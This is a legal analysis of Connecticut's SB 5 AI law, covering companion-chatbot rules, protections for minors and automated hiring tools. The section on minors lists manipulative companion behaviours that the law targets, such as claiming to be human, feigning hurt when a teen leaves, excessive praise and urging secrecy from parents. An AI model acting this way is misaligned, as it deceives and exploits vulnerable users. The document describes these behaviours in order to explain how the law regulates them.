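Lamont wanted a regulatory sandbox, where companies could test AI products under lighter rules, but section 3 requires only a plan for one. The section takes effect on July 1, 2027, and the state's economic development commissioner must send recommendations to the governor and legislature by January 1, 2028. The commissioner must also contact other states about a shared program that might let a company test a product in several states at once. The plan does not exempt companies from any rule unless the legislature passes another law.

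The legislature has since repealed Section 33, which would have created a pilot to test whether private organizations could check AI models for safety. Summaries of SB 5 that still list the pilot are out of date.

Under the original plan, the Department of Consumer Protection would have approved up to five organizations to verify AI models. Each would have had to define an acceptable level of risk, propose ways to measure it, and explain how it would keep checking models after approving them. AI companies that volunteered their models would have gained a modest legal benefit.

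Suppose one of the organizations had verified a model that controls a home-care robot, and the robot later broke a patient's arm. If the patient sued, the court could have considered the company's verification along with the other evidence, as long as the organization had checked for that kind of injury. The company would still have had to defend itself, because section 33 did not make verification a complete defense or require the court to presume that the company had been careful.

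If the Attorney General or a state agency had brought an enforcement action over the same accident, section 33 would have barred the company from using its verification as evidence. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, a company would also have lost the benefit of verification in private suits if it had acted recklessly, misled the organization or failed to make a correction the organization required.

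This design was cautious because it gave companies some reason to seek verification but did not let them protect themselves from the state by choosing a lenient verifier. The idea may return, because the working group still has to evaluate laws on independent verification organizations.

### The Connecticut AI Academy

By December 31, 2026, the Board of Regents for Higher Education must establish the Connecticut AI Academy on behalf of Charter Oak State College, the state's public online college. The academy will offer online courses on using AI responsibly, with material for teenagers, teachers, workers and small businesses, and award certificates and badges. From January 2027, the Labor Department must tell everyone who claims unemployment benefits about the academy. As of early December, there appear to be no news reports that it has opened. State leaders have also promoted the Tech Talent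 Accelerator, a separate program that connects colleges with businesses (Lockhart, 2026, *CT leaders tout efforts to train workforce in AI*).

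## AI companions and their users, from January 2027

From January 1, 2027, sections 4 to 6 of SB 5 regulate chatbots that can sustain a relationship with a user. Operators must watch for signs of suicide, self-harm or violence in users' messages, refer those users to help, and try to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human. If an operator knows or has reason to believe that a user is under 18, it must also take steps to prevent romance, manipulation and several kinds of harmful advice.

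The rules protect anyone who uses an AI companion "for personal use within the state". Read literally, that includes visitors to Connecticut but excludes residents while they are out of state.

### Which chatbots count as companions

An AI companion must give adaptive, human-like responses and be "able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". Both conditions concern what the chatbot can do, so a company can't escape them by advertising its product as an assistant. California's first companion law, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually known as SB 243, adds that the chatbot must be capable of meeting a user's social needs. Connecticut has no such condition, but its list of exclusions is longer. It leaves out:

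- chatbots used only for customer service, technical help, internal research, education, financial services, patient care in a facility or similar purposes, unless the company markets them as companions;
- video game characters that can talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sex;
- stand-alone smart speakers that do not sustain a relationship or say things likely to make users emotionally attached;
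- school tools that serve only curriculum goals and offer no open-ended companionship;
- health tools, such as medication reminders, that have no human-like features and are not designed to meet social or emotional needs;
- narrow tools for a single topic or task, unless their main function is to discuss mental health.

Small design choices can therefore bring a product under the rules. A game character is no longer limited to the game if it asks about the player's day. A smart speaker loses its exclusion if an update lets it remember earlier conversations and build on them as a friend would. A medication reminder with a name and a cheerful personality no longer fits the health exclusion, though it might still qualify as a narrow tool.

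The last exclusion is for companies that supply a model to someone else and do not "solely determine" its use, its interface or the setting in which people encounter it. If a startup builds a companion app on a large developer's model, the startup has to comply and the developer does not. The clause is clumsily drafted because it removes companies from a definition of a technology. A chatbot company could argue that it never solely determines the use, because it supplies its product to individuals who choose the use themselves. That argument would exempt almost every operator, and a court would be unlikely to accept it.

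### Whether ChatGPT is an AI companion

A general chatbot such as ChatGPT is probably an AI companion under the act if it can remember a user's earlier conversations. It gives human-like responses, and someone who discusses a divorce with it every evening can continue from the previous evening's conversation. The act excludes chatbots used only for productivity and research, but that exclusion does not cover a chatbot that the public can ask about anything.

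The lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026) write in *Adam's Law* that California's definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots, because it depends on whether a system can recall past interactions and meet social needs when a user prompts it to. Connecticut's definition should cover at least as many, since it does not require a system to meet social needs.

OpenAI's best counterargument is that remembering facts about someone is not a "relationship," a word the act does not define. The case for exemption is stronger for a version without memory, such as one that people can use without an account, and for an edition that a company provides only for its employees' work. But a company that treats its general chatbot as exempt is taking a considerable risk, because the deaths and lawsuits that led states to write these laws have involved general chatbots as well as companion apps. California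 named its second companion law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT, and eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 over alleged harm to children and deception of adults, as Levy (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

### Detecting a crisis and making a referral

Every AI companion must have a protocol for detecting messages that clearly indicate a risk of suicide, self-harm or imminent physical violence. The operator must also take measures to prevent the companion from encouraging any of these acts. Both duties apply whether the user is an adult or a minor.

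The word "clearly" limits the duty. A user who writes that they plan to end their life has given a clear indication. A message saying that their family would be better off without them would worry a friend, but it may not be clear enough to trigger the duty. An operator that waits for explicit statements could comply with the text and still miss many people in danger.

When the companion detects a clear risk, it must refer the user to mental health evaluation and treatment resources, including the 988 suicide prevention line. If the same user expresses such a risk again, the next referral must be to mental health services and follow "clinical best practices and expertise". Showing the same phone number again would probably not meet that standard. The operator might ask a clinician to design a response that offers to connect the user directly, checks whether they called, and suggests local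 services.

One problem with the second referral is that it has no time limit. If a user receives the 988 number in February and writes about suicide again in November, the operator needs a record of the first referral. An operator that deletes conversations to protect privacy would still have to keep that record.

The other is a drafting error. The Connecticut General Assembly defined a mental health service as a treatment "provided by an operator", meaning whoever runs the AI companion. Taken literally, the law would require an operator to refer a suicidal user to treatment from a chatbot company. Legislators probably wrote the definition for the separate rule on offering mental health services to minors. It is sensible for operators to refer users to licensed human professionals instead, and the state is very unlikely to object.

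The act requires less when a user threatens other people. If a user says they are about to attack a neighbor, the companion must respond with a mental health referral, but the operator does not have to call the police, warn the neighbor or have a person read the conversation.

Operators must publish their protocols prominently on their websites. Researchers and parents will be able to compare the protocols, but will not learn how often they work. From July 1, 2027, California's SB 243 will go further by requiring operators to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year.

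### What "evidence-based" could mean

The act does not define "evidence-based methods" or "clinical best practices", and the Future of Privacy Forum expects operators to have trouble deciding which detection tools and clinical advice meet those standards. A keyword list would be hard to defend, since people describe suicidal thoughts in many ways and use the same words in jokes and song lyrics.

A careful operator could test its detector against a large set of conversations labeled by clinicians and keep the results. It could report how many risky messages the detector misses, how many harmless ones it flags, and whether it still works late in a long conversation. It would also repeat the test after changing the model.

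Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when signs of risk are rare. Suppose a companion has one million conversations a month and 1,000 of them contain a clear sign of risk. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others would lead to 900 correct referrals and miss 100 conversations. It would also lead to 9,990 unnecessary referrals, about 11 for every correct one.

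Showing a crisis line's number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, so most operators should accept more false alarms to miss fewer people who need help. But the second referral is meant to be more intensive, and it would annoy someone whose horror stories trigger the detector every night. The act sets no acceptable rate for either kind of mistake. The Attorney General would therefore have an easier case against an operator that never measured its error rates than against one that measured them and chose a defensible balance.

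### No claim to be human

An operator must take reasonable measures to stop its companion from claiming to be human, including when someone asks. The companion must also not contradict a notice that it is AI. For example, it should not say "Ignore that, I'm real" when a label on the screen identifies it as AI.

The act makes no exception for fiction. An adult might ask a companion to play a detective in a murder mystery, and the detective might mention being born in New Haven. An operator could argue that the character, not the companion, made the claim, and that the user knew the difference. That argument seems right as long as the companion drops the role when the user sincerely asks what it is. The duty to take "reasonable measures" also leaves some room for a harmless line in a story.

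### When a user must receive a notice

The duty to give a notice applies only if a companion would make a reasonable user believe they were talking to a person. This condition could exempt more companions than legislators intended. Someone who downloads an app advertised as an AI girlfriend knows it is AI, however human the conversation feels. New York's 2025 law requires a notice for every AI companion (New York State Senate, *Section 1702*, 2025).

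An operator that must give notice can keep a written notice on screen for the whole conversation. Otherwise, it must give a spoken or written notice at the start of the first interaction in any 24-hour period and repeat it at intervals that depend on the user's age.

Suppose a companion has a human name, a photograph and a realistic voice, could pass for a person, and gives no constant notice that it is an AI. Two users, one aged 15 and the other 40, each start their first conversation of the day at 7:00 p.m. and talk until 9:30. The operator must notify the 15-year-old at 7:00 and then at least hourly, so by 8:00 and again by 9:00. The 40-year-old needs only the notice at 7:00, because the session ends before three hours have passed.

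If the adult keeps talking, the operator must give a notice "at least once during each three-hour-period". The operator could argue that the 7:00 p.m. notice covers the period until 10:00 and that the next one can come any time before 1:00 a.m., almost six hours after the first. A cautious operator would give the second notice by 10:00.

Breaks also affect how many notices a user receives. If the adult had a five-minute chat at breakfast, with a notice, the evening session would not be the first interaction in 24 hours, so the operator would not have to give a notice between 7:00 and 9:30. The 15-year-old would still get hourly notices, but only if the session was continuous, and the act does not specify how long a pause ends a session. A teenager who talks for 50 minutes at a time, six times a day, might receive one notice in five hours of conversation.

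Section 5 also bases the hourly interval on the user's actual age, whereas section 6 takes into account what the operator knew. An operator that shows notices every three hours to a 15-year-old who claimed to be 19 could break the rule without any reason to suspect it. The easiest solution is to show everyone a constant notice or remind everyone hourly. The Future of Privacy Forum also thinks the hourly interval could become the practical default.

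Connecticut's intervals match those of Washington and Georgia, according to Scace, while Oregon requires a notice only every three hours.

### Whether reminders help

The argument for reminders is that they interrupt a growing attachment. New York legislator Bores made this argument in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025), saying that people know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it like a human and respond with real emotions.

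That argument is plausible, but if users already know that the companion is an AI and become attached anyway, telling them again may change little. A reminder is more likely to help someone who is confused, such as a young child, than someone who is lonely and knows the companion is an AI. It may also help more by interrupting the conversation than by informing the user, because a pause gives them a moment to notice how long they have been talking.

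A badly timed reminder might even do harm. Someone who has just disclosed a wish to die could take an automatic message that no human is listening as a rejection. The act makes no exception for a crisis, but it sets only a minimum frequency, so an operator that uses periodic notices could give one early to avoid interrupting a crisis. It could also combine the notice with an offer to reach a person at 988. A constant written notice avoids the problem, though users may stop noticing it.

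### What operators must prevent with minors

For users under 18, Section 6 requires operators to take measures, at least as good as industry standards, to prevent a companion from encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, disordered eating, or illegal use of alcohol or drugs. Operators must also take such measures to prevent the companion from engaging in romantic, erotic or sexually explicit interactions with a minor, or discouraging the minor from seeking help from a professional or an appropriate adult.

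The most unusual part is a list of manipulative techniques that operators must prevent when they are intended to keep a minor talking:

- prompting the minor to use the companion for emotional support or company;
- praising the minor excessively;
- imitating a romantic relationship;
- acting hurt, lonely or abandoned when the minor wants to leave, cut back or delete the account;
- isolating the minor from family and friends or encouraging emotional dependence;
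- encouraging the minor to keep things from parents or other trusted adults;
- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the minor come back often;
- asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going.

Some of these are easy to recognize, such as simulated abandonment when a companion answers "goodnight" with "please don't leave me alone again". Others depend on judgment, because a companion that tells a nervous teenager their poem is wonderful might be praising them excessively or just being kind. The act also does not specify when emotional dependence becomes "inappropriate".

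The intent requirement could make the list hard to enforce. A chatbot has no intent in the ordinary legal sense, so the state would presumably have to look at the operator's. An operator could say it trained its model to be warm and the flattery was an accident. The state could rebut this with internal records, for example if they showed that the company tested two versions of a goodbye message and kept the one that made teenagers stay longer. A separate ban on optimizing engagement in ways that disregard the other rules may help in such a case.

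California's second companion law, set out in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), avoids much of this problem. It requires reasonable measures against praise "disproportionate to the context" and against claims of a special relationship with the child, whether or not anyone meant them to prolong the conversation.

### Mental health support for a 15-year-old

A companion may offer mental health services to a minor only if it meets all of these conditions:

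- it is designed to provide such services;
- its developers use clinical best practices and have made clear who is accountable for any harm;
- the minor and any licensed professional treating them can easily find out what it does, what its limits are and how it uses data;
- it states at the start of every interaction that it is not a licensed professional, and nobody markets it as a substitute for one.

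A general chatbot does not meet the first condition. If a 15-year-old says they have been diagnosed with depression and asks for a treatment plan, the chatbot should not provide one. It can still explain what depression is, suggest talking to a parent or doctor, and give the 988 number, since a referral is not treatment.

The boundary is less clear for everyday worries. The act defines a mental health service as one that treats a "psychiatric disability", and nerves before an exam are not ordinarily a disability. A chatbot that suggests slow breathing before a math test is therefore probably not offering a mental health service. An operator that reads the rule too broadly might make its chatbot refuse to discuss feelings at all, which would leave some teenagers with less help. California's new law has a much stricter exception, which allows a chatbot to diagnose or treat a child only if federal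 law regulates the chatbot as a medical device and a health privacy statute also covers it.

### Parents' tools

An operator must give minors and their parents tools to manage screen time and account settings. The act does not set a time limit, require the operator to turn on any control, or specify how a parent proves that an account belongs to their child. A parent who does not know that their child has an account cannot use the tools.

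The text also gives the tools to minors. It doesn't require a parent's choice to override the minor's, so a teenager might be able to undo a limit that a parent set. A sensible operator would let parents lock the limits they set.

From July 1, 2027, California will instead require protective settings by default. A child will be able to talk to a companion for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, with notifications off and memory of past conversations largely disabled. Only a parent with a linked account will be able to change these settings.

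### What gives an operator "reason to believe" that a user is a minor

Section 6 applies when the operator "knows, or has reason to believe" that a user is under 18. The Future of Privacy Forum says operators may have to consider contextual clues as well as what they know directly. Section 6 does not require an age check, though section 39 will require one on social media platforms from 2028.

Suppose a 15-year-old enters an age of 19 when signing up. A week later the user mentions a ninth-grade teacher, a learner's permit and a mother who takes the phone away at 10 p.m. An adult could make one such remark, for example while helping a child with ninth-grade homework. Together, the remarks give the operator reason to believe that the user is a minor, particularly if its software has already put the account in a teenage group for advertising or recommendations.

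Under a defense in the same section, the operator has not broken the rules on harmful content and manipulation if, before providing the companion, it knew or had reason to believe that the user was an adult. An operator provides the companion again each time the user returns, and by then it has the new evidence. If the defense were read literally to cover only what the operator believed at sign-up, a false age might protect it forever, and companies would have a reason to ignore everything they learned later. The defense does not apply to the duty to offer parental tools.

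To show that it acted properly, an operator could keep a written policy on which clues about a user's age count, test how well its system separates teenagers from adults, and record what it does when the clues conflict. When a user's age is in doubt, switching the account to the protections for minors is easier than defending the decision not to later.

According to Eichen and Leong, a separate California law will soon require phone and computer operating systems to ask for a user's age and pass an age range to apps. The law treats a developer that receives this range as knowing it. If an operator receives a range under 18 for a user in Connecticut, it would have obvious reason to believe that the user is a minor.

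### Industry standards that may get stricter

The act does not name an industry standard for protecting minors, although section 15 names one for provenance data. An operator could compare its measures with competitors' published policies, follow guidance from child safety organizations and keep records of tests in which adults pose as teenagers and try to get forbidden responses. But if most of the industry does little, an operator could match its competitors and still leave children badly protected.

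California's requirements may solve this problem for Connecticut. From July 2027, operators that admit children in California must assess risks before releasing a new chatbot and publish a child safety policy. Large operators must also undergo independent audits by 2029. Once leading companies adopt these practices nationwide, Tong can argue that they have become the industry standard and that a company doing less in Connecticut falls below it.

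The wording still requires operators to take measures rather than guarantee results. If a determined teenager gets one romantic reply from a well-protected companion, the operator has not necessarily broken the law. By contrast, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2025 would have banned chatbots for minors unless companies could ensure that the chatbots would not have sexual conversations or encourage self-harm, according to the Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026).

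### How California and New York compare

All three states require a protocol for users at risk of suicide, but they differ on age, reminders and lawsuits:

| | Connecticut | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2026; most new child safety rules on July 1, 2027 | November 2025; further rules for minors on January 1, 2027 |
| Reminders that it is AI | Hourly for minors and every three hours for adults, if it could pass for human and has no constant notice | Every three hours for known minors in 2026; "periodically" for children from July 2027 | Every three hours for everyone |
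| Finding out who is a minor | No age check required | From 2027, check age or protect everyone | From 2027, several methods of checking age |
| Who can sue | Attorney General | Injured users; from 2027, also public prosecutors over the child safety rules | Attorney General |

California's SB 243 requires operators to send known minors reminders every three hours and take steps against sexually explicit content. A new law, SB 1119, deletes those rules on January 1, 2027, but most of their replacements don't begin until July 1. During those six months, Connecticut will have specific rules for minors on romance, sex and manipulation, while California's AI companion laws will have almost none. California's suicide protocol will still apply to everyone.

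After July, California's rules will be stricter in most respects. If a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, the operator must either notify a parent with a linked account, if that is safe, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. The enacted text allows either response, although Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, describes the parental alert as mandatory. Connecticut's act requires a referral and does not mention alerting parents.

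The larger difference is in the remedies. Under SB 243, a person injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. SB 1119 adds civil penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, and lets a harmed child sue. Connecticut's legislators removed a similar right from SB 5 in April. Section 5 expressly rules out private lawsuits, while Section 6, on minors, provides only that the Attorney General "solely" enforces it. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's analysis reflects the same difference. A parent's lawyer might argue that the omission in Section 6 allows private lawsuits, but the word "solely" makes that argument difficult.

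New York's simpler 2025 law requires operators to make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts and self-harm (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*). This seems easier to meet than Connecticut's evidence-based standard. The New York law does not cover violence against others.

On October 28, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second New York law, which bans 12 kinds of unsafe feature for users under 18. They include pretending to be human, encouraging self-harm and sexual conversation. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies must offer several ways to verify age, including at least one without government identification, and must delete the age data afterwards. The penalty can reach $25,000, and the state will have a website for complaints, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children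 from AI chatbots* (2026). Levy reports that a court can also order a company to shut down the chatbot.

The New York law takes effect on the same day as Connecticut's, so companies that operate in both states will already be checking ages. Using those checks in Connecticut too would resolve most doubts about who is a minor. OpenAI supported California's SB 1119, and Lecher quotes the company as saying that the law combines strong protections with "continued access to useful AI tools". A company that builds the California safeguards for every American user would meet most of Connecticut's rules for minors. It would still need the hourly reminders or a constant notice, the stronger second referral, and a response to threats of violence.

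## Automated tools in hiring, promotion and dismissal

Sections 7 to 14 of SB 5 cover software that helps employers decide whom to hire, promote, discipline or dismiss. Since October 1, 2026, relying on such a tool has not been a defense to a discrimination complaint, and employers must give notice starting a year later. The act does not require employers to test a tool for bias, explain a rejection or let anyone appeal to a human reviewer.

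### No defense, but possible credit for testing

The rule on discrimination complaints probably confirms existing law. Tong had already written in a memo that Connecticut's antidiscrimination laws apply to AI, according to the *Joint Favorable Report* (2026) of the Connecticut General Assembly's General Law Committee. Employers might still have argued that their software made the choice, and the rule bars that defense. A Connecticut employer could not use it in a case like the one described in Consumer Reports' *New Research*, in which a tutoring company settled a federal lawsuit over software that allegedly rejected women over 55 and men over 60.

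The person who complains still has to prove discrimination. The state's Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities, or a court, may then consider whether the employer tested the tool for bias. Under the act, the relevant factors are the test's quality, efficacy, recency, scope and results, and the employer's response to those results. According to *Connecticut's New AI Law Mandates Disclosure of Automated Employment-Related Decision Technology* (Evans, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026), this will mostly affect disparate impact claims, in which a practice that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage.

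The enacted text only lets the commission or court consider an employer's testing, whereas the General Law Committee's version of the bill described testing as a defense. Test results can also be evidence against an employer, for example if they show that its tool ranks older applicants lower and the employer keeps using the tool unchanged.

The new rule appears only in the provisions on employers, not in the neighboring ones on employment agencies and unions. A staffing agency would still have a weak argument for using its software as a defense, because nothing in those provisions allows it.

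### When a tool is a "substantial factor"

Whether the act covers a tool depends mainly on whether its output is a "substantial factor used to make or materially influence" an employment decision. A substantial factor is one that "meaningfully alters the outcome". The act does not define "materially influence" or "meaningfully alters", and the law firm Proskauer, on its Law and the Workplace blog, expects questions about how far the standard reaches.

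Suppose a Connecticut hospital receives 400 applications for a nursing job. A vendor's tool scores each résumé from 0 to 100 by comparing it with the job description. Recruiters read the 40 highest-scoring résumés and reject the other 360 applicants. The score is a substantial factor, even though people choose whom to hire, because nobody reads the low-scoring résumés.

The case would be less clear if recruiters read all 400 résumés with the score beside each one. The hospital could say that the score was only one opinion among several, but anyone checking its records might find that recruiters almost never interviewed applicants who scored below 70. The act exempts purely descriptive information only if nobody relies on it to make or materially influence the decision. Workforce Bulletin says the act does not cover programs that simply collect data for decisions by an employer's staff, which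 is too broad if it means that a tool is exempt whenever a person makes the final decision.

The hospital has to give notice before it can know whether a score changed the result for a particular applicant, and it may never find out. It therefore has to judge the tool by how recruiters generally use it. Colorado's 2024 AI law avoided this problem by covering systems "capable of altering" a decision, a standard the Future of Privacy Forum considers broader than Connecticut's.

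Spreadsheets, databases and similar software are exempt only to the extent that they do not make or materially influence a decision. A spreadsheet with a formula that ranks applicants would not be exempt.

The act covers decisions to hire, promote, discipline or dismiss someone, to renew their employment, to select them for training, or to set their terms of employment. It excludes nonmaterial changes to tasks or hours, and decisions about health and safety, scheduling and planning, or productivity monitoring.

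These exclusions matter most to people who already have a job. If scheduling software cut a nurse's hours from 36 a week to 12, the change would be material, but the hospital could still rely on the separate exclusion for scheduling. That argument would probably succeed, because a decision needs to fit only one exclusion.

If a hospital uses software to track how quickly employees work and fires the slowest, the exemption covers the monitoring but should not cover the dismissals. The hospital could argue that it made the dismissal decisions "with respect to" productivity monitoring, but that reading would exempt many dismissals from a rule that expressly covers them.

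### Who must tell whom, and when

The hospital must give each applicant a written notice before it makes the decision. The notice has six required items:

| Required item | What the hospital could write |
|---|---|
| That the employer uses an automated employment tool | We use software to help screen applications |
| The tool's purpose and the nature of the decision | It ranks applicants to help us decide whom to interview |
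| The tool's trade name | The name under which the vendor sells it |
| The categories of personal data it will process, and how it will assess them | Work history, education, licenses and skills, which it compares with the job description to produce a score |
| The sources of the data | Your résumé and application form |
| The employer's contact information | The recruitment office's phone number and email address |

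An employer that intends a tool to interact with people, such as a chatbot that conducts interviews, must also disclose in plain language that they are interacting with an automated employment tool, unless a reasonable person would find that obvious. The hospital's résumé tool works in the background, so this duty does not apply to it. If the hospital added a chatbot that asked about nursing licenses and used the answers in the score, it would have to make the disclosure. Applicants might recognize the chatbot as software without realizing that it affects who gets an interview.

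The vendor must give the hospital all the information it needs for both kinds of disclosure. This duty applies only if someone marketed, configured, sold or licensed the tool for employment decisions, or contracted for that use. If a recruiter pasted the résumés into a general chatbot, the chatbot's maker would probably have no such duty. The hospital would still have to notify applicants and work out for itself how the chatbot assesses a résumé.

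In practice, the hospital's schedule might look like this:

1. **October 4, 2027:** The vendor gives the hospital the information for the notice.
2. **October 18:** The hospital opens applications, with the notice on the first page of the form. If it uses the chatbot, a message at the start explains what it is.
3. **November 12:** Applications close and the tool scores the résumés.
4. **November 15:** Recruiters choose 40 résumés to read and reject the other 360 applicants. The act does not require the hospital to tell them their scores or why it rejected them.

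The act sets no minimum time between the notice and the decision, so the hospital could perhaps send the notice after the tool has scored everyone, minutes before the rejections. The application form is the safest place for the notice, though, because the ranking is effectively the decision for the 360 applicants whose résumés nobody reads.

The vendor can agree to take over the hospital's disclosure duties in a binding contract that clearly lists them. The duties then seem to pass to the vendor, so the Attorney General would have to pursue the vendor if the notices never went out. Evans and colleagues are unsure whether vendors will offer this to attract customers. The hospital remains responsible for discrimination, because the act allows only the disclosure duties to be transferred.

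Neither company has to reveal trade secrets or other legally protected information. A company that withholds information must say so and give the reason, but nobody has to check whether the information really is a trade secret. Companies are most likely to withhold how the tool assesses personal data, which is also what an applicant would most want to know.

### A missed notice in November 2027 and in January 2028

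Suppose the hospital forgets to give the notice and rejects the 360 applicants on November 15, 2027. If the Attorney General decides that the hospital can cure the violation, he or she may send it a notice of violation before suing. If the hospital receives that notice on December 1, it has until January 30, 2028, to cure the violation. The cure can come after December 31, 2027, because that cutoff applies to the date of the violation.

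The Attorney General does not have to give employers an opportunity to cure a violation. Evans and colleagues read the provision this way, but Workforce Bulletin incorrectly says that the Attorney General "will" give them one.

The hospital has no obvious way to cure this violation, because applicants had to receive the notice before the decision and an email in December would come too late. The most convincing cure would be to send the notice, reopen the applications and decide again. If someone had already started the job, the Attorney General might accept a corrected form for future applicants, or might conclude that no cure was possible and sue.

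If the hospital rejected the applicants on January 5, 2028, the act would not provide for a cure notice. The Attorney General could sue immediately or send a warning letter first. The applicants could not sue over the hospital's failure to notify them in either case. They could file a discrimination complaint, but they might never learn that a tool had ranked them.

### What the act leaves out

The act does not require employers to commission bias audits, assess a tool's likely effects, offer an appeal or let people opt out. Holland & Knight's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* notes that it also does not use the term "algorithmic discrimination", which was central to the earlier fights over Maroney's bills.

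Connecticut legislators had a much stronger proposal in front of them. The legislature's labor committee approved Senate Bill 435 by 9–4 in March 2026. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 435* (2026), that bill would have:

- required an independent bias audit before an employer used a tool and every year afterwards, with a public summary;
- stopped an employer from using a tool that an audit found to have a disparate impact, unless it made corrections that the labor commissioner approved;
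- required a trained person with the power to change the result to review every decision;
- let applicants and employees see and correct their data, appeal, and sue.

It would also have made the vendor and the employer jointly liable and barred them from withholding trade secrets that people needed to exercise their rights. SB 5 has none of these protections.

At the March hearing on SB 5, Ed Hawthorne, president of the Connecticut AFL-CIO, called for impact assessments, human review of all AI decisions and a private right of action. He also asked legislators to remove the trade secret exception and to require a notice every time someone interacts with a tool. Connecticut Voices for Children, a research and advocacy group, called the exception for obvious interactions a loophole. Both were criticizing an earlier draft that included some appeal and review rights. The enacted text dropped those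 rights, so the objections apply to it with more force.

Employers replied that the rules were unnecessary. Chris Davis of the business association CBIA testified that state law already protected employees, and asked for narrower definitions and an exemption for small businesses. NECTA, which represents cable and telecommunications companies, wanted the rules to cover only decisions that no person oversees. The American Staffing Association said its members could not comply with requirements for opt-outs or for notices after a decision. Legislators dropped both requirements and added the cure period that NECTA had requested, but CBIA still complained of "costly new compliance obligations" in *Senate Passes Sweeping AI Mandates* (2026).

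Discrimination law already covered these decisions, as Davis said, but applicants can hardly challenge a tool they don't know about, and the notice addresses that problem. NECTA's proposal would have exempted most of the tools that matter, including the hospital's if a recruiter approved the rejections. NECTA's complaint that bias testing has no clear standards is stronger, and New York City's experience supports it.

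### New York City's audit law

New York City has required bias audits and notices since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check it every year for differences by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates in the city, who can ask for an alternative process or an accommodation, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

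Few employers published audit reports or notices at first under New York City's Local Law 144. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports 19 audits in the law's first six months. In *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so those figures do not prove that most employers broke it. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule a person. Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer with no audit has no such tool, has concluded that its tool falls outside the rules, or is ignoring them.

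In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the agency that enforces New York City's law on automated hiring tools and called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that the agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. When the auditors called the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the right agency. The agency has agreed to most of the recommended changes.

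Connecticut's rule could fail in the same way. Employers will decide for themselves whether a tool is a substantial factor, and an applicant who receives no notice has no obvious reason to complain. Violations may also be harder to find than in New York. Connecticut employers do not have to publish anything, so researchers would have to apply for jobs to see the notices. Connecticut's definition is wider, though, and could cover a score that recruiters weigh equally with an interview, which New York's rules would probably leave out.

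Even an honestly conducted audit can miss bias. For tools that produce scores, New York's test compares the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (2023), an analysis of this measure, argues that it cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the score distribution.

For example, suppose 200 men and 200 women apply to the hospital, and its tool scores 100 of each above the median. The audit would find no difference. But the recruiters read only the top 40 résumés, and if 32 of those came from men and eight from women, men would be four times as likely to have their résumés read.

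Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also found problems with the law's metrics, its coverage of demographic groups and the reliability of the data. They work for an auditing company and have an interest in better audits, but the limits on coverage are clear from the law itself, which does not require tests for age or disability. The hospital could therefore pass its audit with a tool that rejected nearly everyone over 50.

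These failures are a reason to improve audits rather than abandon them. SB 435 would have had auditors examine error rates and the effects of cutoffs like the hospital's top 40. But a notice at least reaches the person concerned, and Connecticut would have gained little by copying Local Law 144 unchanged.

### Experiments on bias in AI hiring

Recent experiments have found racial bias in both directions. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 language models about 24,000 pairs of applications that were identical except for names typical of Black or white Americans. Each model answered yes or no to offering a phone interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, said yes to applications with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the models from 2024 or later significantly favored white names, and nine favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points.

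The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while most later models favored women, one of them by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no significant difference by race or gender.

The results were different for salary estimates. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions with the same work history, education and skills. On average, all five gave the male versions higher estimates, by about 1% to 2.8%, or roughly $600 to $1,700 on a $60,000 salary. One of the models was GPT-4o mini, released in 2024.

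The salary gap reflected word choice as well as gender. The male versions used words such as "decisive", while the female versions used words such as "empathetic". When Keita and colleagues separated the two effects, names, titles and pronouns explained about a third to three-fifths of the gap in the cases where they had a detectable effect. But real applicants may also describe themselves in such words, and a tool that assigns them lower salaries on that basis could still produce a disparate impact.

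Telling a model to be fair may not prevent bias. Keita and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which simple anti-bias instructions stopped working once the researchers added realistic context about the job. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, favoring Black and female candidates.

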